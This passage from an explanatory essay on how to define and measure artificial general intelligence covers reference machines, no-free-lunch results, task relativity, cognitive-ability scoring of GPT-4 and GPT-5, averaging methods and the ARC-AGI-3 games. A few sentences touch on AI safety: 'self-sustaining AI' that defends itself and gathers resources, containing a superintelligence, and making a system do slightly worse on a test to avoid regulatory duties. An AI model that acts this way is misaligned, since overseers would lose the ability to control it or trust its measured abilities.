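Leike and Hutter designed their examples to cause problems, and they call one of the machines in their proofs unnatural, so their result does not show that reasonable reference machines disagree much in practice. But anyone who wants to use the formula has to say what makes a machine natural, and nobody has a good answer. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers requiring that a short program be able to translate between the chosen machine and some standard one, but points out that someone must then choose the standard machine. The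 formula avoids a list of human tasks, but it requires choosing a reference machine, which affects the ranking just as much.

### No free lunch and "The Relativity of AGI"

A simple example shows the general reason why the choice of tasks keeps coming up. Suppose a program is given two binary digits and has to predict a third. If it predicts 0 after 00, it is right about 000 and wrong about 001, and the same trade-off applies after 01, 10 and 11. So every program is right on exactly half of the eight possible sequences.

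The "no free lunch" theorems extend this result to learning and optimisation in general. If every logically possible problem counts equally, all methods do equally well on average, so a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others. Therefore, no system can be good at learning across all logically possible problems.

The no-free-lunch theorems do not prevent one system from being good at all the tasks people care about, because those tasks have a great deal in common, such as the same physics, languages and arithmetic. Most logically possible problems have no pattern to learn, and people do not need help with those. In most logically possible worlds, for example, the sun's having risen every day so far would be no evidence that it will rise tomorrow. But someone who calls a system general still has to specify, at least roughly, which tasks it is general over.

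*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) turns this requirement into a formal definition. Under this definition, a system is AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution that fixes how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as time, memory and computing power. The system must also meet nine conditions. One is breadth, which means that it must reach a set score with at least a set probability on a task drawn at random. Others concern learning, robustness and tool use. The definition mostly tests ability, but the last condition tests a propensity. It requires the system to keep to constraints, including safety constraints, so a highly capable system that often violated them would not be AGI.

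Majumdar's central theorem is that the same system can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof compares a world that contains only a task the system does well with a world that contains only a task it does badly. He also shows that if the distribution could be anything, the highest average score anyone could guarantee is the system's score on its worst task. A system that does 999 tasks perfectly and scores zero on one would have a guaranteed average of zero.

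The theorem is correct and useful, since it shows that people who claim to have built AGI must name their tasks. Majumdar goes too far when he dismisses forecasts of AGI as category errors. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 usually means a system that can do the mental work people do now. That distribution of tasks is vague, and making it more precise would help, but it gives the forecast some meaning.

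He also overstates how fragile generality is. He writes that an "arbitrarily small" change in the mix of tasks can make a system stop counting as AGI. But his breadth condition lets a system fail on a certain share of tasks, so a change matters only if it pushes failures past that limit. If the limit is 5% and the system currently fails on 1%, a change that affects less than 4% of the mix cannot push it over. A system that already fails on 4.9% of tasks, though, is fragile. Majumdar makes a similar mistake in a theorem about robustness, where he treats any loss of performance as a breach even though his condition tolerates some.

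Majumdar argues that nobody can certify AGI, based on Rice's theorem from computability theory. Under this theorem, except in trivial cases, no program can examine the code of an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether it behaves in a given way. Majumdar defines AGI by how a system behaves, so he concludes that no computable procedure can take the description of an arbitrary system and always determine correctly whether it is AGI. He also concludes that a system cannot run such a procedure on itself.

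Even if this is right, examiners might still be able to certify a particular system. The computability argument about containing superintelligence likewise doesn't settle what can be shown about particular designs. Examiners could also use a procedure that sometimes returns "don't know", or settle for strong evidence. Suppose they draw 300 tasks at random from the agreed distribution and the system passes them all. A system that failed on 1% of such tasks would have about a 5% chance of doing that. People approve medicines on this kind of evidence, though it falls short of proof.

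The proof also has a gap. Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar considers only systems that stay within a fixed budget. If the list of tasks is finite and every attempt has a time limit, an examiner could in principle run the system on every task and record the results, though this might take far too long.

### Are people general?

Most definitions of AGI use people as the example of a general intelligence. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, deny that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way. One of them, the leading AI researcher Yann LeCun, has long criticized the term AGI.

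Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution made people good at what survival required and that people do not notice what they cannot do. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess player ever, but a programmer can now write software that beats him without much difficulty. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. Some animals can find their way by echo, which people do poorly. If people are not general, then a machine that matches them is not general either, and "artificial general intelligence" is the wrong name for it.

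Demis Hassabis had already replied to LeCun on X in December 2025, writing that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, who disagree with them, Hassabis and Musk hold that a human brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

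Hassabis is right that "general" ordinarily means broad. A general practitioner treats a wide range of illnesses but does not perform brain surgery. Likewise, Carlsen's losses to a computer do not make human intelligence narrow. But the appeal to unlimited time and memory doesn't help Hassabis's case much, because a laptop with both could also compute anything computable, even if it is running a program that only plays chess. People are general in a useful sense because of the range of things they can learn in a few years from ordinary experience. That range has limits and comes in degrees, unlike the theoretical ability to compute anything computable.

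Goldfeder and colleagues propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" in place of AGI. A system would qualify if it could adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks beyond human ability. They would measure how quickly the system acquires new skills, which they consider more practical than testing an ever-growing list of existing ones. The AI researcher François Chollet similarly defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills.

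Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialised systems outperform general ones when computing power is limited. They expect a system that only folds proteins to beat one that also does laundry, because the second system has less computing power left for proteins. Training on several tasks can make a system worse at each of them when the tasks compete, but, as they acknowledge, it can also help when the tasks share an underlying structure. They add that some apparently general models work by sending each query to a specialised part of the model. Someone judging the whole system would still call such a model general, just as a hospital can treat most illnesses although each of its doctors specialises.

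Goldfeder and colleagues' definition also leaves the old questions open. A system that can learn to beat people at anything they do is extremely general in Morris and colleagues' sense, whatever it is called. To measure how quickly it learns, an examiner still has to choose which tasks to teach it. Goldfeder and colleagues include tasks beyond human reach only if they have "utility", and leave others to decide what counts as useful. Their proposal does distinguish the ability to learn from existing skill, which people often confuse. A system that knows nothing about accountancy on Monday and outperforms accountants by Friday has the adaptability they want, but a test of its skills on Monday would miss it.

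### What correlated test scores show

One way to judge whether a system is general might be to look for a single general ability behind its scores. Psychologists have done this with people for about a century. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman called the common factor behind this pattern g, for general intelligence, as Legg and Hutter recount. Some psychologists define intelligence as g, while others put g at the top of a hierarchy, with more specialised abilities below it.

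Researchers can apply the same statistics to AI by treating each model as a test-taker. Ilić and Gignac did this with language models, and the research organisation Epoch AI separately analysed benchmark scores. Both found that one factor explains much of the variation between models, so if you know how good a model is overall, you can predict a good deal about its score on any particular test.

The finding is about differences between models, and it can hold even when every model is narrow. Here are invented scores, out of 100, for three models:

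| | Language | Mathematics | Coding | Map reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 30 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Medium model | 60 | 55 | 50 | 5 |
| Large model | 90 | 85 | 80 | 5 |

One factor explains all the variation in this table. Each step up in size adds 30 points to language, mathematics and coding, so you can work out all three scores from any one of them. Yet every model is very bad at map reading. This weakness doesn't affect the analysis because the models are all equally bad, and nobody would have noticed it if the researchers had not included a map-reading test.

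Models can also do well on every test without sharing a strong common factor. Suppose ten models all score between 95 and 99 on every test, and the small differences between them are random. One factor would then explain very little of the variation in their scores. A strong common factor is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for any one model to be general.

We can also infer little about the cause of a correlation between AI systems' scores on different skills. Developers who use more data and computing power may improve many separate skills at once, just as richer schools may have both better orchestras and better football teams without a single talent behind both.

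The common factor behind these correlations is still some evidence that language models improve across a range of tasks together, since a collection of specialists such as Deep Blue, AlphaFold and Grammarly would show nothing like this pattern. It also lets a forecaster estimate a new model's score on an expensive test from its scores on cheap ones. But to find out whether that model is general, the forecaster has to look at the model's own scores, including those on tasks where other models tend to fail.

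### Comparing two uneven systems

Suppose examiners agree on 100 tasks and count them equally. System A reaches the human median on 90 of them and expert level on 10. System B reaches the median on 60 and expert level on 50. (The tasks done at expert level are among those done at the median.)

If generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level, which of two systems is more general can depend on the level chosen. System A reaches the median level on 90 tasks and expert level on 10, while system B reaches the median level on 60 and expert level on 50. A is therefore more general at the median level, and B is more general at expert level. Someone who wants an office assistant that can attempt nearly anything may prefer A. A research laboratory that needs expert work, and has people to do the rest, would probably prefer B.

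A single score hides a judgment about how much expertise should count relative to breadth. Suppose a system gets one point for each task it does at the median level or better, and w extra points for each of those it also does at expert level. Someone has to choose w, because it can't be derived mathematically. System A does 90 tasks at the median level or better, 10 of them at expert level, so it scores 90 + 10w. System B does 60, 50 of them at expert level, so it scores 60 + 50w. The two tie when w is 0.75, B scores higher when w is larger, and A scores higher when it is smaller.

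The levels that Morris and colleagues propose would not settle the question either, unless they specify what share of tasks counts as "most". If it means more than half, both systems are Competent AGI, and B is one task short of Expert AGI. If it means at least 80%, A is Competent AGI and B is not. A small improvement in B could therefore put it a level above A under the first reading but would leave it below A under the second.

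Weighting the tasks by how often people need them could change the result again. The ten tasks at which A falls short might be common and make up 30% of an office's work, while the forty at which B falls short might be rare and make up 10%. A would then reach the median on 70% of the work and B on 90%, and B would be more general at both levels.

If one system does everything that another does, at least as well, and does some things better, it is more general on any reasonable weighting. But many pairs of real systems will be like A and B, where the question of which is more general has no answer until someone specifies the tasks, their weights and the level.

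### Drawing a line on a continuous scale

People often draw lines on continuous scales. A driver at 51 kilometres an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 49, but a speed limit of 50 works because everyone knows what is measured and where the limit is. A line between narrow and general AI could work the same way if it were equally specific.

An examiner might call a system general at the median level if it matches the median skilled adult on at least 80% of tasks drawn at random from a published catalogue, with the tools and time limit stated for each task. The catalogue could draw on descriptions of paid work or on the test batteries psychologists give people. It would need new tasks from time to time, because developers could train their systems on the old ones.

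The rule should probably also set a minimum for each domain, such as passing half its tasks. System A passes 90 of the 100 tasks, but if its ten failures are all the tasks in one domain, such as spatial reasoning, few people would call it general without a caveat. A minimum for each domain brings back the problem of how to divide the tasks into domains, so the examiners would have to fix the list of domains before they saw any results.

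Examiners also need to allow for chance. If a system passes 82% of 400 randomly drawn tasks, its true rate could easily be from 78% to 86%, so they cannot be confident that it meets the threshold. They could add a third verdict, "too close to call", and run more tests when a system receives it. With 1,600 tasks, the margin shrinks to about two points either way.

A system near the threshold might gain the label one month and lose it the next because the catalogue changed slightly. To prevent this, the examiners could award the label at 80%, withdraw it only below 75%, and revise the catalogue on fixed dates.

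The threshold for calling a system general depends on the purpose of the classification. A safety regulator who misses a broadly capable system may do more harm than one who inspects a narrow system unnecessarily, so the regulator has reason to set a low threshold. Two companies whose contract ends when one of them builds AGI may want a much higher one, because a false alarm would be expensive. The EU's legal test for general-purpose models serves another purpose, so its threshold need not match either of these.

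A single threshold is a poor choice for some purposes. If a developer has no duties when its system passes 79% of tasks but many when it passes 80%, it has a strong incentive to dispute individual tasks or to make the system do slightly worse on the test. A regulator could instead require every developer to publish the share of tasks its system passes at the median and expert levels, and add duties in steps as those shares rise.

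## Scoring a system against human cognitive abilities

Psychologists have spent more than a century working out which mental abilities people have and how to test them, so their tests are an obvious source for a catalogue of tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turned such tests into a score out of 100. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues proposed comparing a system with a sample of adults on ten mental faculties and reporting all ten results.

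Both groups judge a system by its abilities and leave human control out of the score. Hendrycks and colleagues put "self-sustaining AI", which can run indefinitely, gather resources and defend itself, in a separate category and say it could arrive before or after AGI.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which researchers developed by giving people many different tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together. The theory has a general factor, g, at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory.

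An examiner scores a system in four steps:

1. Take ten broad abilities and allot 10 points to each.
2. Divide each ability's points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), 2 for theory of mind (working out what other people know), 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation.
3. Give the system tasks for each narrow ability and judge by hand how many of the points it has earned.
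4. Add up the points. A system with 100 is AGI.

Many of the tasks are easy for people. In one theory-of-mind question, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till. The crisps inside are mouldy, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know. The examiner can test adaptation with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule and has to work it out from being told "right" or "wrong". To test long-term memory storage, a user might ask the system to summarise the ending of a draft novel she showed it the day before.

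Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half of induction, all of adaptation |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Most tasks with sounds and images |
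| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Made-up facts, some kinds of fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, finding paths, half of perception |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, music |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

More than half of GPT-5's missing points (22 of 43) are in the three memory abilities. It could not remember the previous day's conversation, even though it could discuss almost any subject. Hendrycks and colleagues call this profile "jagged" because it combines high scores for knowledge, literacy and mathematics with severe weaknesses elsewhere.

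A score of 100 is a high bar. The sample questions include the molecular geometry of sulphur tetrafluoride and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and many graduates would lose points on both. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything they test, and that a college degree alone would not be enough to reach it. They do not report how a sample of real adults would score, so their paper does not show how unusual such a person is.

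Graders also have a good deal of discretion. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders will disagree, but say that anyone can publish an estimate and let readers decide whether it is reasonable. This works for a public debate but would work less well for a contract, because two graders who differed by one point on each of the ten abilities, always in the same direction, would end up 10 points apart.

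OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5, so the score of 57 doesn't describe its latest systems. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for their definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4, a model from early 2026, to beat 57 with a good harness, especially on memory, but he very much doubted that it would reach 100. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, said that what GPT-6 Astra learns "dies with the run". If so, the gap in memory, the biggest in GPT-5's profile, had not fully closed a year later. But Forrester was commenting on one set of puzzles and did not run the memory tests.

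### Comparing a system with a sample of adults

Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier efforts, including Hendrycks and colleagues', do not cover all of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Their list has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. They add two faculties that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition.

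The examiner first gives the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. Burnell and colleagues want tasks that the developers have never seen, because a system trained on the answers could pass without having the faculty. They also want an outside party to check the tasks and the results. The tasks should differ in format, since a system may do well on multiple-choice questions for reasons that have little to do with the faculty. They should also include some that are easy for people but hard for machines.

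Next, a large group of people attempts the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. They want a wide range of people, but they also want to know how a system would handle situations that require adult knowledge and some formal education.

Finally, the examiner calculates what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty. If it does better than 620 of 1,000 people at reasoning, its reasoning is at the 62nd percentile. The ten percentiles make up the system's profile, and Burnell and colleagues do not combine them into one number.

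Burnell and colleagues illustrate the procedure with three imaginary systems and give no results for real ones. Scoring real systems would be very difficult because good private tests do not yet exist for several of the faculties. They announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

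Neither procedure could identify a superintelligence, because a system slightly better than everyone would get the same result as one that is vastly better. The highest possible score on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues use is 100 points, and the best possible result in a comparison with a sample of people is to outperform all of them.

### What an average can hide

The total that Hendrycks and colleagues report equals the average of a system's ten results. As percentages of full marks, GPT-5's results are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, which average 57.

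An average lets a strength make up for a weakness. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that general intelligence doesn't work like this. A person's reasoning depends on working memory, for example, and the weakest part of a machine can limit the whole. He would therefore use a family of averages known as generalized means:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores for the ten abilities, and p controls how far a high score can make up for a low one. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which falls even further when one score is low.

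For example, a system that scores 50 on each of two abilities has a mean of 50 for every value of p. A system that scores 90 on one and 10 on the other has an arithmetic mean of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18.

No value of p is obviously correct, so Fourati calculates the mean for every value from −1 to 1 and averages the results. This combined score is 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4. For GPT-5, he used an earlier version of the profile, which averages 58. The published profile gives a combined score of about 23.

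A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage would make its overall score 0 however well it did on everything else. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with one millionth of full marks. The other nine scores, written as fractions, multiply to about 0.00726. Multiplying that by one millionth and taking the tenth root gives about 15%. If the replacement is one hundredth of full marks, the result is about 39%.

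The choice affects most of his figures. Here are the results for the published profile:

| | Zero replaced by one millionth | Zero replaced by one hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57 | 57 |
| Geometric mean | 15 | 39 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.001 | 9 |
| Combined score | 23 | 36 |

Fourati describes the replacement as the smallest competence a test could detect, and one hundredth seems closer to that. If a system fails all 300 questions on a test, the examiner can be fairly confident its success rate is below about 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million questions. The low combined score of 24 therefore results partly from an arbitrary choice, though GPT-5 still scores far below 57 with the larger replacement.

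Fourati also tries raising only the score for long-term memory storage, from 0 to 30. On the published profile, this raises the arithmetic mean by only 3 points, to 60, but the geometric mean from 15 to 54. Someone who thinks memory is holding the whole system back will find the geometric mean more informative. But almost all of its increase comes from no longer having a zero, and the system could still be quite forgetful.

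As further support, Fourati points out that his combined scores are close to the models' results on two hard reasoning tests. GPT-5 scored about 10% to 18%, depending on the version, on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak evidence, because a model's score depends on how hard the designers made the test, and scores on easier tests might have matched the arithmetic mean instead.

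The larger difficulty is that some abilities are less essential than others. Suppose a deaf professor got full marks on nine abilities and zero for auditory processing. Her arithmetic mean would be 90, and her geometric mean, with Fourati's replacement for the zero, would be 25. Nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues similarly write that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. A missing ability limits a system only on tasks that need it, and a zero for long-term memory would affect far more tasks than a zero for rhythm.

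Splitting abilities more finely makes the problem worse, because with enough subdivisions everybody would have a zero somewhere. Fourati recalculated each of the ten scores as a geometric mean of its parts. GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning fell from 70 to 19, or to 5 if every part counted equally, mainly because the model failed at adaptation, which is worth one point out of ten.

Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept the complaint about averages. They say a system with a score of 90 and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. Fourati also thinks no single number can fully capture general intelligence. Both views are close to that of Burnell and colleagues, who never calculate a total.

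### Beating the median on all ten faculties

If a contract or a law mentions AGI, someone still has to decide from a system's profile whether it qualifies. One natural rule would be that a system is AGI if it beats the median adult on all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with such a profile to do well in many real situations, but they do not define AGI this way.

Few ordinary people would pass, even though the rule sounds like a description of one. By definition, half the sample is above the median on any one faculty. If the ten faculties were independent, the share above the median on all of them would be (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%.

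In reality, people's scores on different mental tests are correlated, as Spearman found. If scores followed normal distributions (bell curves) and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about 9% of people would be above the median on all ten faculties.

The 9% follows from a simple model in which each person gets eleven random numbers from the same bell curve, one for each of the ten faculties and one for a general handicap. A person's score on a faculty is that faculty's number minus the handicap, which gives any two faculty scores a correlation of 0.5. The median score is zero, so a person is above the median on every faculty only if the handicap is the smallest of the eleven numbers, which happens one time in eleven.

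By the same arithmetic, a system that passes could match far fewer than half of people on all ten faculties at once. Burnell and colleagues write that it would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample, which is true of each faculty separately, but the half is different each time. Under the same assumptions, a system exactly at the median on every faculty would match only about 9% of people on all ten. A system at the 99th percentile on every faculty, which Burnell and colleagues also consider, would match at least 90% of people on all ten, because at most 1% could beat it on each faculty and so at most 10% could beat it on at least one.

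It may still be reasonable to demand more of a system than most people could manage. An office worker who is very bad at planning can leave it to a colleague, but if a firm replaced all its workers with copies of one system, every copy would have the same weakness. But anyone who uses the rule should describe it as requiring that a system have no below-average faculty, since "as capable as a typical person" would be misleading.

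The rule is also sensitive to noise. Burnell and colleagues warn that AI systems can give very different results when they repeat the same task. Suppose a system passes each faculty's test 95% of the time, and its failures on different tests are unrelated. It would pass all ten only about 60% of the time. The examiners would need to use long or repeated tests and decide in advance how to treat a near miss.

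### Whether human tests suit machines

A short test can tell us a lot about a person because human abilities tend to go together. Full marks for mathematics, for example, are normally good evidence that someone has a working long-term memory, because it is hard to learn calculus without one. This inference fails for GPT-5, which Hendrycks and colleagues gave full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories. GPT-5 learned its mathematics in training and stopped learning after that.

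A blog post, *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), relays the researcher Valerio Capraro's related objection that totally different processes can produce the same behaviour. A student who solves a problem and a student who remembers the answer may write down the same thing. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that people who think AGI has arrived confuse high test scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. Gary Marcus also co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, so he evidently thinks that some tests are worth having.

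Tests designed for humans can also make a system look worse than it is. ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다* ("AGI Will Come in 2028") reports that the researchers behind the definition found GPT-5's reasoning close to human level on text problems, but worse when it had to find the rule in a set of pictures. They suspected that it had trouble perceiving the pictures, in which case the test measured perception as well as reasoning.

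Hendrycks and colleagues respond to these worries by testing many narrow abilities separately, so that a strength in one is less likely to hide a weakness in another. They also define each task in general terms instead of relying on a fixed set of questions, so an examiner can reword a question or write a new one to catch a system that has memorised the answers. They usually treat passing an existing set of questions as necessary for having an ability, but not as proof of it.

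Burnell and colleagues judge what a system accomplishes, not how. They don't divide memory into short-term and long-term stores, because that division comes from research on human brains and may not apply to machines. Hendrycks and colleagues do divide it, and give 30 of their 100 points to its parts. People read by sight or touch, while a language model receives text as codes for pieces of words. Burnell and colleagues allow for such differences in how machines take in information, and suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page.

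In deciding whether a system is AGI, it seems right to ignore how it produces its results if they hold up on new tasks in new formats. Capraro's point still matters, because a system that works in an unfamiliar way may fail in unfamiliar places, where examiners who know only how people fail may not think to look. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

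The link between test scores and useful work also needs more evidence. Burnell and colleagues have theoretical reasons to think that each faculty matters in practice, but they say researchers still have to demonstrate this. For example, they expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long projects. Todd guesses that even a score of 100 on the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues would not be enough for AGI, because some important abilities are hard to test. One of his examples of what AI could not yet do in early 2026 was organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, which takes many days.

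### Tools that stand in for missing abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for ways a system's strengths can compensate for its weaknesses. A model that cannot store new memories may still be able to take in hundreds of pages at once, so its users paste in all the earlier conversations each time. A model that misremembers facts can search for them. In both cases the user may get the right answer without noticing the weakness.

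They think such workarounds make a system look more general than it is, because they fail on larger tasks. Rereading everything is slow and expensive, and becomes unworkable once a task has produced weeks of material. A search tool can find facts in a database, but it doesn't give a system the experience a person gains in a month at a new job.

Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, would count a system's built-in tools as part of it. The two positions can lead to different verdicts. For example, the agent that pays a small company's invoices might save its owner's instruction about duplicate bills in a file that it reads every morning, and still treat duplicates correctly a week later. If the file counts as memory, the agent has passed one of the tests of long-term memory storage. If GPT-5 could have passed all of those tests with such a file, its total would have been 67.

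The fairest test is probably one long enough for a bad workaround to fail. The owner could give the agent two hundred corrections over three months, some of which replace earlier ones, and see whether it applies the right one without a reminder. If it does, it matters little that the memory is in a file. Hendrycks and colleagues might not object, since they suggest that a real long-term memory could be an added module that keeps adjusting the model as it gains experience.

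Researchers can also report results with and without the extra tools. *MemGround* (2026), a set of memory tests in the form of games, first tested GPT-5.2 with only its training and what fitted into its context window (the text it can take in at one time), and then with two add-on memory systems. The results without the add-ons help identify what the model itself lacks, while the results with them are useful to someone considering using it. The label should specify which configuration it applies to, since a different harness can change a score as much as it changed Astra's on ARC-AGI-3.

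### Choosing the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues give all ten abilities equal weight to reward breadth, but they admit that other weightings could be reasonable. GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to 50 if the three memory abilities counted double, and would rise to 66 if general knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted double instead.

The choice of abilities also affects the total. Burnell and colleagues treat memory as one faculty. If Hendrycks and colleagues had averaged their three memory abilities into one and weighted the resulting eight abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored 65. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed but don't count it as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Removing only speed from Hendrycks and colleagues' original list would have given GPT-5 a score of 60.

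Burnell and colleagues do not weight the ten faculties against each other, but scoring a single faculty still involves weights. To place a system at the 62nd percentile for memory, an examiner has to combine its results on remembering facts, events and skills. The simplest way is to average them. Burnell and colleagues also mention item response theory, a statistical method that estimates ability from which questions a test-taker gets right and how hard those questions are, though the examiner would still have to choose the questions.

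If the threshold is 100, the weights do not affect which systems get the label, as long as every ability has some weight, because a system needs full marks on all of them. The weights can matter if the threshold is slightly lower. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, told ZDNet Korea that he saw a 50% chance of a model scoring 95 or more by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model with full marks on nine abilities and half marks on long-term memory storage would score exactly 95. If storage counted double, the same model would score about 91 and fall short of 95.

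## Measuring how well a system learns new tasks and how long it can work

A total score for the ten abilities doesn't show how the system acquired them, however an examiner weights them. A system may do well on a reasoning test because it reasons well, or because its developers trained it on thousands of similar questions. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues that this difference is what matters. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills.

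### Skill that developers can buy

A person who plays chess well must have learned it using abilities that are also useful for other tasks. Deep Blue didn't need those abilities because its programmers did most of the thinking in advance. Chollet calls this "buying" skill. Developers can do it by building knowledge into a program, as IBM did, or by giving the program ever more examples. For example, a program could store millions of positions from a video game, each with a good move, and handle a new position by looking up the most similar one. With enough positions, it could play extremely well, but it might fail if the rules changed.

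A high score on a task that a system has practised is weak evidence of how well it would do on a new one. To compare two systems fairly, an examiner would have to consider how much each knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the test differed from the practice. Suppose two systems with the same starting knowledge pass the same accountancy exam, one after a hundred worked examples and the other after ten million. Chollet would call the first system more intelligent.

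Like Goldfeder and colleagues, Chollet thinks human intelligence is suited to only a small part of all conceivable problems, much as a fit person can run, swim and climb mountains but could not survive on Venus. He would therefore measure AI against people on the kinds of task people can do, and he rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure every possible agent on a single scale.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to it. This matters for the AGI label because an employer who replaces her accountants with software may not care how many examples the software needed. Chollet himself accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when people only want a fixed task done. Learning efficiency matters more in the many jobs where the work keeps changing or nobody has ten million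 examples.

### Games without instructions

Chollet's paper included a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the third version, which replaces the puzzles with small games. Chollet co-founded the foundation.

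Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can use up to five keys, press an undo button and click on a cell, but isn't told what the controls do or how to win. In one game, the player has to discover that one key rotates a bucket, that another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to reproduce a pattern in the corner. The designers avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, such as green for "go". The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

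The score depends on how many moves the system needs compared with people:

level score = (human moves / system's moves)²

If a person finishes a level in 10 moves and the system takes 20, the system gets 25% for that level. An unfinished level scores zero. ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the human number of moves, so by this formula a finished level earns at least 4%. Later levels count for more, and the last level of a five-level game is worth a third of the game's score.

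*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats efficiency in moves as efficiency in learning, which is only partly right. A system that had trained on thousands of similar games would also need few moves, and the count would leave out that practice. By Chollet's own argument, such skill would come from the practice and would not show that the system learns efficiently. The test therefore measures learning only if the games are unlike those the system has trained on. ARC Prize keeps 110 of the 135 games private and makes them deliberately different from the 25 public ones. It also checks whether two games are too alike by asking if one program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate programs.

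ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. It had ten members of the public try each game and kept only games that at least two of them finished, so a typical person might well fail some. The human move count used for comparison is roughly the median among only those who completed the level. A system that scores 100% therefore matches a typical successful player on every level, which few people could do.

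### From 0.50% to 30.16%

When ARC Prize released the games in March 2026, the best score on the semi-private set was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 of their replays on the public games to explain their low scores. ARC Prize used AI coding assistants for the first pass and checked the findings by hand.

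Most often, the models noticed what a control did but not why it mattered. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one key rotated the bucket, and two moves later it had seen that another key dipped it. But it never combined these into a plan to turn the bucket, dip it and copy the pattern.

The models also mistook the games for ones in their training data, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout and wasted its moves testing the wrong ideas.

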